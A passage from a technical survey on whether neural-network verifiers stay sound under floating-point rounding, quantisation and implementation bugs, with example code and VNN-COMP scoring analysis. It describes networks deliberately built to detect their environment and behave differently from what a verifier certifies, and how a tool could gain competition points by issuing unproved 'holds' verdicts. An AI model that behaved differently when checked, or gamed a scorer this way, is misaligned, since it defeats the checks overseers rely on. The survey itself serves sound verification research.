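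In the example, γ is about 3 × 2^−53 and the absolute values add up to about 2^54, so the error is at most about 6 and every order of addition gives a result between about −4 and 8. This interval contains 0, 1 and 2, so a verifier that uses it can't prove "y is at least 1". Bounds that hold only with high probability can be tighter, but they don't protect against someone who has chosen the weights so that the errors add up.

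### An experiment with altered networks

Szász and colleagues also tested several well-known verification methods. To mislead the verifiers, they created networks that detect features of the environment, such as precision or the order of operations, and behave differently depending on what they detect. Such a network can work correctly in the environment the verifier assumes and wrongly in the one where it is deployed.

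All the tested verifiers were vulnerable to these attacks, so none has deployment soundness. The table of sums shows how a verifier can miss the changed behaviour. The interval computed in the first order contains only one of the three machine results, so a proof based on it doesn't cover a machine that adds in another order.

A verifier can bound the network's exact output correctly and still certify behaviour that the deployed network doesn't have. Safe rounding in the verifier alone doesn't prevent this, though it would have prevented MIPVerify's failure on the network with the huge weight ω, where the verdict was false even in exact arithmetic.

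A single network built to mislead a verifier is enough to refute the tool's claim to deployment soundness, because soundness allows no exceptions. Szász and colleagues designed their networks for this purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how often the problem affects networks that nobody has tampered with. The problem matters most to someone who verifies a model from an untrusted supplier and then runs it on different hardware.

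### What happens on ordinary networks

Murray provides the most direct evidence on ordinary networks. The experiments used the Lipschitz certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which computes in exact fractions, so if the network's output contradicts the certificate for an image, the error must come from rounding in the network. The test models were classifiers for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, all running in 32-bit arithmetic.

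In one search, Murray started from a test image, crossed the boundary between two classes and then moved back towards it in ever smaller steps. This produced false certificates for all three models, but the two differently classified inputs in each pair were only about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 apart, whereas the standard distances for these models are 0.141 to 0.3. A Lipschitz certifier overestimates how much a network's output can change, but this margin evidently doesn't rule out false certificates.

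Another search tested what matters to a user, which is whether any certified test image has a misclassified neighbour within the standard distance when both images use ordinary 8-bit pixel values. It found none for the three models. It could have missed some, but there is reason to expect few or none, because the rounding errors would have to exceed both the margin by which the image passed the check and the slack in the certifier's bounds. In these models the errors are tiny, and most images pass by a comfortable margin.

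Murray then altered the models by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. The constants increased the effect of rounding about a millionfold but left the certifier's calculations almost unchanged. The altered MNIST model classified 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly, down from 98.40 per cent. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and the search found misclassified neighbours for 24 of those approved. It also found them for 204 Fashion MNIST images (2.5 per cent of those approved) and 370 CIFAR-10 images (7.9 per cent).

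These findings agree with those of Jia and Rinard, who contradicted MIPVerify's results on ordinary classifiers by choosing images whose worst margin was almost zero. Rounding errors are therefore unlikely to invalidate a verifier's result for an ordinary 32-bit classifier when the margins are well above zero. But a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't measure rounding errors, so it can't distinguish an ordinary model from an altered one.

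Lower precision makes the problem worse for ordinary models too. When Murray ran the same classifiers in 16-bit arithmetic, the contradicting pairs were between about 0.0004 and 0.009 apart, thousands of times farther apart than in 32-bit arithmetic.

Manino and colleagues saw a related effect when they translated VNN-COMP networks into C programs. They took 208 properties for which competition tools had found counterexamples and ran those counterexamples on the C programs. For two of the properties (about 1 per cent), none of the known counterexamples still violated the property. In these cases, the change of environment removed a violation rather than creating one.

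### Verifying the program that will run

One way to settle the precision and the order of operations is to verify the network's code. C code specifies each operation and when it happens, so Manino and colleagues tested whether general-purpose software verifiers could prove properties of networks written in C. These tools model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. The user writes the property as a condition in the program, and the verifier searches for an input that violates it.

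Working at this level exposes errors that a proof about real numbers can't detect. SoftSign is an activation function defined as x / (|x| + 1), which people use as a cheaper replacement for the sigmoid. In exact arithmetic it never decreases. In 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does:

1. At x = 15, the denominator is 16 and the result is 0.9375.
2. The third representable number above 15 is about 15.00000286. Adding 1 should give 16.00000286, but representable numbers above 16 are twice as far apart, and the sum rounds up to about 16.00000381.
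3. The denominator is now too large, so the result drops to about 0.93749994. The exact value would have risen slightly.

A verifier that applies the endpoint rule to the SoftSign values the machine computes can therefore issue a false certificate. On the interval from 14 to 15.00000286, the larger endpoint value is about 0.93749994, so the verifier would certify that the output stays below 0.9375, even though the output at x = 15 equals 0.9375.

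SoftSign is not unusual in this respect. Manino and colleagues wrote 115 properties of activation and mathematical functions, such as "the exponential never decreases" and "the logarithm reverses the exponential". They checked the properties by brute force in 32-bit arithmetic and found that 29 were false.

The full benchmark contains 912 programs, ranging from single functions to complete networks. The property holds in 450 of them and fails in the other 462. Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of computing time for each program.

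| Tool | Correct verdicts | False "holds" | False "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent. For the rest, they ran out of time or memory, stopped with an error, or returned "unknown". Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't falsely certify a network. PeSCo made a more serious error by wrongly returning "holds" for ten programs. It returned "holds" for 34 programs in total, so almost a third of its certificates were false. All ten were for small ReLU networks that encode logical formulas.

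One cause of wrong verdicts is the C mathematics library. The exact results of math.h functions such as exp and tanh depend on the implementation, and a verifier that doesn't have their code has to make assumptions about what they return. Manino and colleagues repeated the test on the 180 benchmark programs that call these functions, this time including the source code of the MUSL library. Almost all the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka disappeared, and the number of correct ones hardly changed. But CPAChecker and PeSCo, which had given only three verdicts between them on these programs, gave 64 with MUSL, most of them wrong.

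Including the library's code also makes the proof depend on that library, so a result for MUSL's tanh doesn't automatically apply to a device with a different one. Correctly rounded libraries such as CORE-MATH, which the researchers also tried, would reduce this problem. A correctly rounded function always returns the representable number nearest to the exact value, so two libraries that correctly round the same function must agree on every input, apart from how they break ties. However, CORE-MATH's sine and cosine use 128-bit arithmetic internally, which most of the verifiers don't support.

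Another cause was a bug in ESBMC, a tool that all the researchers contribute to. Its versions from around 2022 and 2023 suddenly began returning "holds" far more often, and many of these verdicts were wrong. The team traced them to a faulty implementation of k-induction, a technique for proving properties of loops. Nobody had noticed the fault until an earlier edition of the benchmark supplied programs with known answers. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero in the 2024 version. It rose to ten in 2025 and returned to zero in 2026, although the 2026 version solved only 114 programs correctly, down from 231 the year before.

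Software verifiers are also far from handling networks of a useful size. On average, the tools correctly solved 42 per cent of the programs that contain a single layer with at most ten inputs. The average was 3 per cent for the reinforcement-learning networks taken from VNN-COMP, and only CBMC solved any of them. No tool solved any of the 35 programs in the other VNN-COMP group, which concerns probability density. These networks have at most a few hundred neurons, whereas verifiers that assume real arithmetic can handle more than a million, according to Manino and colleagues.

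A proof about C code assumes that the compiler preserves the arithmetic. Some settings let the compiler reorder additions, and many processors can combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once. The proof applies to the device only if the compiler settings match the verifier's assumptions.

### Adding a rounding allowance to a Lipschitz certificate

Murray takes a cheaper approach, which bounds the network's total rounding error and subtracts it from the margin. The usual certificate requires the margin at x to exceed the Lipschitz constant L times the permitted distance ε. No Lipschitz constant can describe the deployed network, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. The proof therefore switches to the exact network and back:

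1. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin m minus a bound E1 on the rounding error at x.
2. The exact margin at any permitted input x′ is lower by at most Lε.
3. The computed margin at x′ is lower again by at most E2, a bound on the rounding error that is valid for every permitted input.

The deployed network keeps its classification if m − E1 − Lε − E2 > 0 for every competing class. Suppose m is 0.5, L is 1 and ε is 0.3. The ordinary check, which omits E1 and E2, passes because 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If E1 and E2 are each 0.000001, the full check also passes. If someone alters the weights so that rounding has a million times the effect, E1 and E2 are each 1, and the full check fails because 0.5 − 1 − 0.3 − 1 = −1.8.

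The method computes the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer amplifies the error it receives and adds new rounding errors, which grow with the size of the numbers in the layer. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.000001, the bound after ten layers is about 0.001. Before each layer, the certifier also checks that no permitted input can cause an overflow, since the error formulas don't apply to infinite values.

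The guarantee covers only activation functions that do not round, such as ReLU, and excludes sigmoid and tanh. Murray's program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks. The machine must also round every operation to the nearest value and keep very small numbers instead of replacing them with zero. TensorFlow's 32-bit code replaces them, so the experiments ran the networks with NumPy. Murray gives modified formulas for machines that replace very small numbers with zero, but leaves fused operations, special hardware routines and low-precision accelerators to future work.

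The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory only for additions performed in a fixed sequential order. The extension to other orders relies on the standard mathematical result. The Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof. Murray states that generative AI wrote that program and helped with the Rocq proofs. Rocq would reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but only testing and review could catch errors in the Python code. The program's exact-arithmetic part reproduces the results of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on their three image models.

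The table compares the share of test examples that the certifier approves under exact arithmetic with the share it approves for 32-bit execution. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten letters and digits. For the last column, the user also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measures how far the 32-bit values are from the 64-bit ones. This smaller measured difference, plus a proven allowance for the errors of the 64-bit run, replaces part of the worst-case error bound.

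| Model | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case bounds | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, whose images contain more numbers, so the rounding errors are larger, while the distance ε for which the model must be robust is smaller. The size of the network does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST-ByClass model has the same architecture and loses only 1.16 percentage points. The certifier rejected every false certificate that the earlier searches had found, and approved nothing on the altered models at the standard distances.

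Precision largely determines whether the method is useful. In 64-bit arithmetic, allowing for rounding error loses no certificates on these models, but in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier issues none. It rejects any model in which a layer's number of inputs multiplied by the unit roundoff u is 1 or more. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs and a 16-bit unit roundoff of 2^−11, the product is 1.5.

For comparison, Murray ran GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, on the five image models. Its 32-bit mode verified 90.46 per cent of the MNIST images but at most 0.02 per cent on each of the other four models. A modified version that deliberately underestimated the rounding errors still lost most of its certificates on three models. GPUPoly checked a smaller set of inputs than the other tool, which should have made its task easier.

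Murray describes DeepZ and DeepPoly as sound for floating-point execution, although they were among the tools that failed the tests by Szász and colleagues. Both can be true if the soundness claim covers only one precision and order of operations. GPUPoly, for example, has separate modes for 64-bit and 32-bit execution, and a certificate from the 64-bit mode doesn't apply to 32-bit execution. A claim of floating-point soundness is therefore of little use unless the developer states the precision and order of operations it covers.

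Szász's group at the University of Szeged is working on two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which Szász (2026) announced in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of slides from February. According to the slides, the verifiers include an algorithm that handles the effect of addition order on floating-point sums, and they are the only ones that correctly bound the group's altered networks. Szász gives no figures for speed, network size or precision, and describes the work as in preparation for publication. Murray's error bound also covers every order of addition for the networks it supports, so these two may not remain the only verifiers that can do this.

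### Quantised networks

Quantisation replaces a network's weights, and often its intermediate values, with low-precision numbers such as 8-bit integers. This makes the network faster, but Szász notes that many studies have found a considerable loss of accuracy. Using integers makes verification easier in one respect and harder in others.

Integer addition is exact as long as the result fits, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 128 × 128 = 16,384 in absolute value. A signed 32-bit total can therefore hold 131,071 such products without overflowing, far more than the 784 added for each neuron in the first layer of a typical MNIST classifier. A verifier can check once for each layer that the total fits. If it might not, the verifier has to model exactly how the hardware handles overflow, since some processors wrap round to negative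 numbers and others stop at the largest value.

Most quantised networks then scale the total back to 8 bits, which involves rounding again. The verifier must use the same rounding rule as the device. For example, 2.5 becomes 2 if ties go to the even number and 3 if they go away from zero, so a verifier that uses the even rule may certify "the value is at most 2" for a device that outputs 3. Devices also usually replace values outside the 8-bit range with the nearest value inside it, and the verifier must apply the same limits.

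A proof about the original network doesn't carry over to the quantised one. Suppose a network computes y = 0.26x for x between 0 and 1, so the property "y is at most 0.28" holds. If quantisation rounds the weight to the nearest tenth, the network computes 0.3x and violates the property at x = 1. Differential verification can help by bounding the difference between the two networks over the whole input set. But Murray points out that these methods assume both networks run in real arithmetic. They account for the change from 0.26 to 0.3 but not the rounding that happens while the quantised network runs.

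Verifying the quantised network directly avoids this gap but requires a tool that models its arithmetic exactly. One such tool, QNNVerifier, translates the network into C and passes it to a software verifier, so it has the size limits that Manino and colleagues found. They also mention indications that verification in real arithmetic is fundamentally easier computationally than bit-precise verification.

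## How unsupported cases become false certificates, and how to prevent it

Every verifier eventually encounters a case that its proof method doesn't cover, such as an operator without a rule or a query construct that its parser doesn't support. This is harmless if the program stops or returns "unknown". A false certificate results when the program continues and reaches the line that returns "holds".

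A verifier reads the input files, builds an internal network, computes bounds or constraints, splits the problem if necessary and chooses a verdict. An error at one stage often leaves only a small trace for the next, such as a NaN, an empty list or an unusual status code. If the verifier returns "holds" whenever no test has failed, an error that the developers didn't foresee can end in a certificate. A safer verifier starts from "unknown" and returns "holds" only after establishing every part of the proof. Verifiers can break this rule in at least five ways.

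### An operator that the program skips

An importer usually has a table that maps each operator's name to a bound rule. The faulty version applies a rule if it finds one and otherwise does nothing:

```
for node in graph:
    if node.op in rules:
        bounds = rules[node.op](bounds)
```

The bounds then pass through an unknown operator unchanged. Suppose a network computes y = x² for x between 1 and 3, and the verifier has no rule for squaring. It keeps [1, 3] as the output range and certifies "y is at most 4", although x = 3 gives 9. Shape inference can't catch the error, because squaring doesn't change the size of an array. The corrected version stops:

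```
for node in graph:
    if node.op not in rules:
        return "error: no rule for " + node.op
    bounds = rules[node.op](bounds)
```

Some operators do nothing in a deployed network, which makes it tempting to skip unsupported operators. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons during training and afterwards passes its input through unchanged. It appears in a VNN-COMP benchmark whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft components. The verifier should handle Dropout with an explicit rule that also checks that the file doesn't set the operator to training mode.

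Leaving an operator out of a solver model, as the code in the survey by Liu and colleagues does, is safe because the operator's output stays unrestricted. Skipping an operator in bound propagation is unsafe because the verifier then treats the operator's output as equal to its input.

### A bound that is not a number

A NaN among the bounds, like those that Zombori and colleagues saw in Neurify, can slip through the final test. Here "margins" lists the lower bounds on the correct class's lead over each competing class:

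```
if any(m <= 0 for m in margins):
    return "unknown"
return "holds"
```

With bounds of 0.3 and NaN, this returns "holds". The corrected version asks for positive evidence:

```
if len(margins) > 0 and all(m > 0 for m in margins):
    return "holds"
return "unknown"
```

The two tests agree for ordinary numbers, so the error is easy to miss in review. The length check is necessary because "all" is true of an empty list, and the list of margins may be empty if a parser drops every output constraint. A VNN-LIB query without output constraints counts every permitted input as a violation, so "holds" would be wrong.

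A verifier can handle an unsupported operator cautiously by assuming that the operator's output lies between −∞ and ∞, but this can produce a NaN. If the next layer multiplies that output by a weight of 0, the verifier computes 0 × ∞, which is NaN in floating-point arithmetic. The correct product is 0, because the real output is finite, so the verifier needs a special case for zero weights.

A NaN can also disappear before the final test. In Python, max(0, NaN) returns 0, so a ReLU rule written this way turns an undefined upper bound into 0. The neuron then appears to be permanently off, and the remaining layers receive ordinary numbers. The verifier should therefore check for NaNs after every operation that could produce one.

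### An input set with nothing in it

Every property holds on an empty input set, because the set contains no counterexample. Mishandling an unsupported construct in the query can make the input set empty. Suppose the network computes y = x, the permitted inputs are [0, 1] or [2, 3], and the property is "y is at most 2.5". A parser that doesn't support alternatives might join all the inequalities with "and". No x is both at most 1 and at least 2, so the verifier returns "holds", although x = 3 violates the property.

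The faulty version starts the proof immediately:

```
inputs = read_inputs(query)
return verify(network, inputs, property)
```

The corrected version first looks for a permitted input:

```
inputs = read_inputs(query)
if find_point(inputs) is None:
    return "error: no permitted input found"
return verify(network, inputs, property)
```

To check whether a box is empty, the program only has to compare its lower and upper limits. For a polytope, it can use a linear solver to look for a point and then check that point against the constraints. If the query lists several boxes, the program should test each one, because an empty box probably indicates a mistake even when the others contain inputs.

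The test applies only to the set the user supplied. Branch and bound legitimately creates empty pieces, which the verifier can discard once it has proved them empty. In the two-neuron example, no input makes both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) positive, so the verifier can discard that combination.

A competition tool should still answer "unsat" to a query with an empty input set, because "unsat" means only that no counterexample exists. But an error is more useful to an engineer, because few people mean to verify a network on no inputs.

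### A solver that gives up

A verifier that asks a solver for a counterexample may treat every failure to find one as a proof:

```
status, x = solve(violation_constraints)
if status == OPTIMAL:
    return "violated", x
return "holds"
```

The printed versions of NSVerify and MIPVerify contain this error. Solvers can stop for many reasons. Gurobi, for example, has separate status codes for reaching a time limit, for numerical trouble and for a problem that is "infeasible or unbounded". Only a status of "infeasible" supports "holds", and a solution should pass a check on the real network before the verifier reports it:

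```
status, x = solve(violation_constraints)
if status == INFEASIBLE:
    return "holds"
if x is not None and violates(network, x):
    return "violated", x
return "unknown"
```

Here "violates" also checks that x lies in the input set. The corrected code still accepts the solver's report of "infeasible" without checking it, and such a report caused MIPVerify's failure on the network with the huge weight. A stricter program would require the solver to return the combination of constraints that produces the contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such a combination exists for every infeasible set of linear constraints. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, uses this lemma in a checker for verifiers' proofs.

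A related bug appeared in a real verifier. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, found it with test problems whose answers they knew in advance, though they withhold the tool's name. The verifier simplified a mixed-integer problem before solving it. When the property had several alternative violations, this step returned the status of the last alternative only:

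```
for violation in alternatives:
    status = presolve(violation)
return status
```

Suppose an image belongs to class 1, and a permitted change can make class 2 win but not class 3. The first search finds a violation and the second proves that none exists, so the program returns "unsat". Listing the classes in the other order would have given "sat". The correct rule combines all the results:

```
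results = [presolve(v) for v in alternatives]
if any(r == SAT for r in results):
    return "sat"
if len(results) > 0 and all(r == UNSAT for r in results):
    return "unsat"
return "unknown"
```

### Pieces that nobody checked

Branch and bound keeps a queue of pieces that it still has to prove. This loop loses some of them:

```
while queue and time_left():
    piece = queue.pop()
    try:
        if not proved(piece):
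            queue.extend(split(piece))
    except Exception:
        continue
return "holds"
```

The loop ends when the queue is empty or when time runs out, but the last line treats both as success. The exception handler also discards any piece that causes an error, such as running out of memory. The corrected loop keeps track of both:

```
unresolved = 0
while queue:
    if not time_left():
        return "timeout"
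    piece = queue.pop()
    try:
        if not proved(piece):
            queue.extend(split(piece))
    except Exception:
        unresolved += 1
if unresolved > 0:
    return "unknown"
return "holds"
```

The faulty loop discards the part of the input set where the counterexamples are. Suppose y = x on [0, 1] and the property is "y is at most 0.9". The verifier quickly proves the pieces below 0.9, but it can never prove a piece that contains a violation. It keeps splitting such pieces until it runs out of time or memory, and the loop then discards the ones it hasn't proved.

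Even the best verifiers regularly run out of time. Ladner and colleagues reproduce a benchmark description that covers six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, or about 5 per cent. A verifier with the faulty loop would have certified all 2,994.

### Three safe responses

When a verifier meets an unsupported case, it can refuse before the run, substitute a relaxation that contains every possible output, or return "unknown".

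A verifier should refuse a case when the problem is visible in the files, such as an unknown operator or data type. Refusing takes seconds, so the user can switch to another tool before using hours of computing time. However, the user gets no result, even if the operator hardly affects the property.

A refusal should list every problem at once, so that the user doesn't discover them one at a time. The compiler TVM does this. In the forum thread *The following operators are not implemented*, a user's conversion from PyTorch stopped with a single error that listed three operators. Someone replied that TVM could add support for one of them, but that the user would have to remove another, a custom operation written in Python, from the model. If a verifier's user did the same, the certificate would cover the shortened model but not the original.

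Substituting a relaxation is right when someone has proved limits on the operator's output. For example, a verifier without a precise rule for sine can still use the range [−1, 1]. For y = 2 + 0.1·sin(x), this puts y between 1.9 and 2.1, which proves that y is at most 2.5 for every x. These bounds are too loose to prove that y is at most 2.05 for x between 0 and 0.1, although the true maximum there is about 2.01. Using a relaxation loses precision and requires proving the relaxation correct.

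Software can take over part of that work. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a method for checking bound rules written in ConstraintFlow, a special-purpose language. To test whether the method catches unsound rules, the researchers introduced random faults, such as replacing a plus with a minus, max with min, or a neuron's lower bound with its upper bound, all easy mistakes to make when writing a rule by hand. The paper notes that an attention layer, the central component of a Transformer, is a composition of simpler operations, including exponentials and reciprocals. A verifier with sound rules for those operations can therefore process the whole layer without a separate rule.

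A verifier should return "unknown" when the problem appears only during the run, such as a NaN, numerical failure or exhausted time limit. The user has then spent computing time without learning anything about the property, so the verifier should at least record the reason. Manino and colleagues divide the inconclusive results of their eight software verifiers into exhausted resources and defences against unsupported features. More memory may help with the first kind but not the second.

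### Lists of permitted and forbidden operators

A program that refuses unsupported operators needs a list of the operators it accepts or of those it rejects. AMD's *Unsupported Operators* page lists the rejected ones for Vitis AI, which runs networks on the company's AI processors. If a model contains any operator on the list, such as NonZero or Unique, the whole model runs on the CPU instead. The page also excludes every operator introduced after opset 22. A list of rejected operators needs such a cut-off because it can't include operators that don't exist yet. The cut-off still doesn't cover custom operators, which ONNX lets anyone define.

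The opposite approach is to list the operators the program can handle. Aidge, an open-source platform with its own ONNX importer, provides a function that returns the operators its importer supports. If such a list comes from the table the importer itself uses, it can't become outdated the way a hand-written page can. Aidge's conversion functions must return the empty value None when they fail to convert an operator. A verifier built this way would have to treat None as a refusal, because ignoring it would skip the operator.

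For a verifier, a list of permitted operators is better than a list of forbidden ones. If the developers forget an entry, the verifier refuses a network that it could have handled, and someone reports the problem. An operator missing from a list of forbidden ones can lead to a false certificate, which might go unnoticed. AMD's choice is more reasonable for software that runs networks, where mistakes are easier to notice.

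Each operator's entry, such as the one for Softmax, should state the opsets, data types and attribute values that the rule covers, as well as the operator's name. The importer must compare all of these with the model file.

### What existing tools do with an unknown operator

auto_LiRPA is the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple. An early user report, which survives on a third-party site as Lightrun's *BatchNorm2d support*, describes what version 0.1 did with a model that contained batch normalisation. The program stopped with an error while building its internal network, before it had computed any bounds. This was safe but not very informative, and the user asked whether it was a bug. The library has evidently moved on, since α,β-CROWN now competes on benchmarks with batch normalisation.

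auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* page explains how users can add an operator that the library doesn't support. The user first defines the computation so that it appears as a named operator in the ONNX graph. Next, the user writes a class that computes the operator's bounds. Finally, the user passes the library a dictionary that links the name to the class.

This is a way to substitute a relaxation, but it makes the user responsible for soundness. The instructions don't include a step that proves the bounds correct. A user who registers a SiLU class that uses the endpoint rule will get the same false bounds as before, but they will seem more trustworthy because an established verifier reports them. A certificate that depends on a custom class should therefore identify that class.

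ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes a partial safeguard. According to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues, it runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the results lie within the computed bounds. A result outside the bounds proves there is an error, but even if every sample passes, the bounds may still be wrong for inputs that weren't sampled.

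Other tools have narrower limits, such as Bright, from the University of Kent, which supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. Users can't tell from such a description what happens when a network contains something else. They can find out by giving the tool a network with a single operator and a property that is plainly false. For example, a tool that skips squaring will certify that x² is at most 4 on [1, 3].

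General-purpose software verifiers often fail to reach a verdict. In the experiment by Manino and colleagues, 2LS returned "unknown" for 894 of the 912 programs, and CBMC stopped with an error on 340. PeSCo is dangerous for safety work because it issued false certificates, whereas 2LS is only unhelpful.

SobolBox avoids the problem because it only runs the network. It needs no rules for operators and can process any model that ONNX software can execute.

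### What the competition rewards

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer, zero for "unknown", a timeout or an error, and −150 for a wrong answer. A tool that has failed to prove a property scores zero if it returns "unknown". If it returns "holds" instead, it gains 10 points when the property is true and loses 150 when it is false.

Let p be the probability that the property is true, and d the probability that someone catches the claim if it is false. The chance of a penalty is q = d(1 − p), so the expected score is

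10(1 − q) − 150q = 10 − 160q = 10 − 160d(1 − p).

Claiming "holds" raises the expected score whenever q, the probability that the claim is false and the organisers catch it, is below 1/16. If they catch every false claim, p, the probability that the property holds, must exceed 0.9375. If they catch a quarter of them, p must exceed 0.75. If they catch fewer than one in sixteen, claiming "holds" raises the expected score even when the property is certainly false.

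The value of d depends on the other entrants, because the organisers usually don't know the correct answer. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. Troxell and colleagues note that if no tool finds one, the competition treats the property as true. A false "unsat" is therefore least likely to be penalised on the problems whose counterexamples are hardest to find. Under the 2026 rules, a near-miss counterexample can't be used to penalise an "unsat" answer. This prevents penalties caused by rounding errors, but it may also lower d slightly. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers where a benchmark has them, which would raise d to 1 for those problems.

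SobolBox offers a rough test of these calculations because it is a falsifier that also answers "unsat". The report on the previous year's competition, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), gives two sets of results. In one, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers reran it. The other allowed a tolerance of 10^−6. The table scores SobolBox's main-track results using the points for individual answers.

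| Edition and check | Accepted "unsat" answers | Incorrect answers | Points before normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, exact | 1,122 | 55 | 11,220 − 8,250 = 2,970 |
| 2025, tolerance of 10^−6 | 740 | 437 | 7,400 − 65,550 = −58,150 |
| 2026 | 204 | 2 | 2,040 − 300 = 1,740 |

The third column may include some "violated" answers without a valid counterexample. If every answer in that column was a false "unsat", the organisers in 2025 refuted 4.7 per cent of SobolBox's claims under the exact check, which is below the break-even point of 6.25 per cent. With the small tolerance, they refuted 37 per cent.

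The change in tolerance reclassified 382 "unsat" answers as incorrect, about a third of those that had passed the exact check. Some of the 382 properties may be true, because a tolerance can count a point that only nearly violates a property as a violation. Among the tools that aim to give proofs, NNV lost 19 "unsat" answers, CORA 18, NeuralSAT 12 and PyRAT 2, while α,β-CROWN and nnenum lost none.

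The published scores suggest that the real penalty is much weaker than −150. With a penalty of −150, each of the 382 answers would have gone from 10 points to −150, for a total loss of 61,120 points. The organisers convert the points on each benchmark to a scale on which the best tool gets 100. SobolBox's largest benchmark, safeNLP, has 1,080 problems and is worth at most 10,800 points. Even if all 382 answers belonged to safeNLP, SobolBox should have lost at least 566 points on the converted scale. Its overall score fell by only 64.3 points, from 593.3 to 529.0.

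The likely explanation is that a benchmark score can't fall below zero, although the published rules don't mention such a limit. Agate's final score of exactly 0 in 2026, after 955 incorrect answers, fits this explanation too. If there is such a limit, a tool with no points on a benchmark can answer "holds" to every remaining problem without lowering its score, whatever the value of p.

None of this shows that developers gamble deliberately, and SobolBox's developer is open about the tool's unsoundness. The more cautious SuperSimple finished ninth in the main track in 2026, three places above SobolBox. But a developer may gain points by leaving one of the five errors in place, and the scores give little reason to look for it.

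A larger penalty would only partly help. The organisers would have to raise it from 150 to 990 so that gambling improves a tool's expected score only when fewer than 1 per cent of its claims fail. This would also penalise a careful tool more for a single bug or rounding error, and would not affect a score already at the floor. Removing the floor and using more problems with known answers would help more.

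### Verdicts for answers without a proof

SobolBox returns "unknown" for networks with more than 21,201 effective inputs, the limit of its sampling method. Its mode for networks with binary inputs and outputs never reports "unsat" because, according to the developer, a random search can't prove that a property holds everywhere. The same reason applies to the ordinary mode, but that mode does report "unsat".

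NNV and its successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, can prove properties with star sets, but also have a probabilistic mode based on conformal prediction. In its simplest form, this method runs the network on random inputs and records the largest output. For a new input from the same distribution, the chance that the output exceeds the largest of n earlier ones is at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 samples, this bound is 0.1 per cent. The method needs no rules for the operators and works on networks too large for exact analysis.

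This guarantee is valid for a randomly drawn input, but not for every input. Suppose x is uniformly distributed on [0, 1], and the output y exceeds 0.5 only on an interval of width 0.0001. The probability that all 999 samples miss that interval is about 90 per cent. When they do, the method reports a bound below 0.5, and a verifier that translates this into "holds" for the property "y is at most 0.5" issues a false certificate. An attacker who can choose the input will pick one from that interval.

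NNV's developers state that the method gives only probabilistic guarantees. But the competition's totals don't separate probabilistic answers from the others, so a reader can't tell whether any of NNV's 1,028 "unsat" answers in 2026 came from the probabilistic mode. Kaulen and colleagues don't link the 19 answers that NNV lost in 2025 to that mode.

Such answers need their own verdicts. A falsifier could report "no counterexample found" and the number of inputs it tried. A probabilistic tool could report "holds with probability at least 0.999", with the input distribution and the number of samples. The probability means little without the distribution, because a network can be reliable on typical images and fail on unusual ones. The tool should also state whether the probability is about the property holding for a new input or about the whole procedure giving a wrong bound.

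A high-confidence answer is more useful than "unknown" to an engineer who is deciding where to look next, especially for networks that no sound tool can handle. Separate verdicts would preserve that information and let the organisers measure how often each kind of answer is right. Under the present rules, however, a developer who adopted them would probably lose 10 points for every answer that used to count as a correct "unsat". The competition could rank these answers separately. Programs that understand only the five standard verdicts should treat the new verdicts as "unknown".

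## Testing verifiers and checking their answers

Exposing a false "holds" verdict requires finding a counterexample the verifier missed or a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Users can compare several verifiers' results, run the verifiers on problems with known answers, compare the computed bounds with the network's actual outputs, or require a proof that another program can check.

### Comparing tools with each other

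VNN-COMP relies mainly on comparison, so a false "unsat" survives if no other tool finds a counterexample.

In 2023 the developers of α,β-CROWN contributed a benchmark of vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues recount that no entrant found a counterexample to any of its properties, and that Marabou reported that all of them held. Marabou's verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver, so it hadn't proved the properties, though some of them may well be true.

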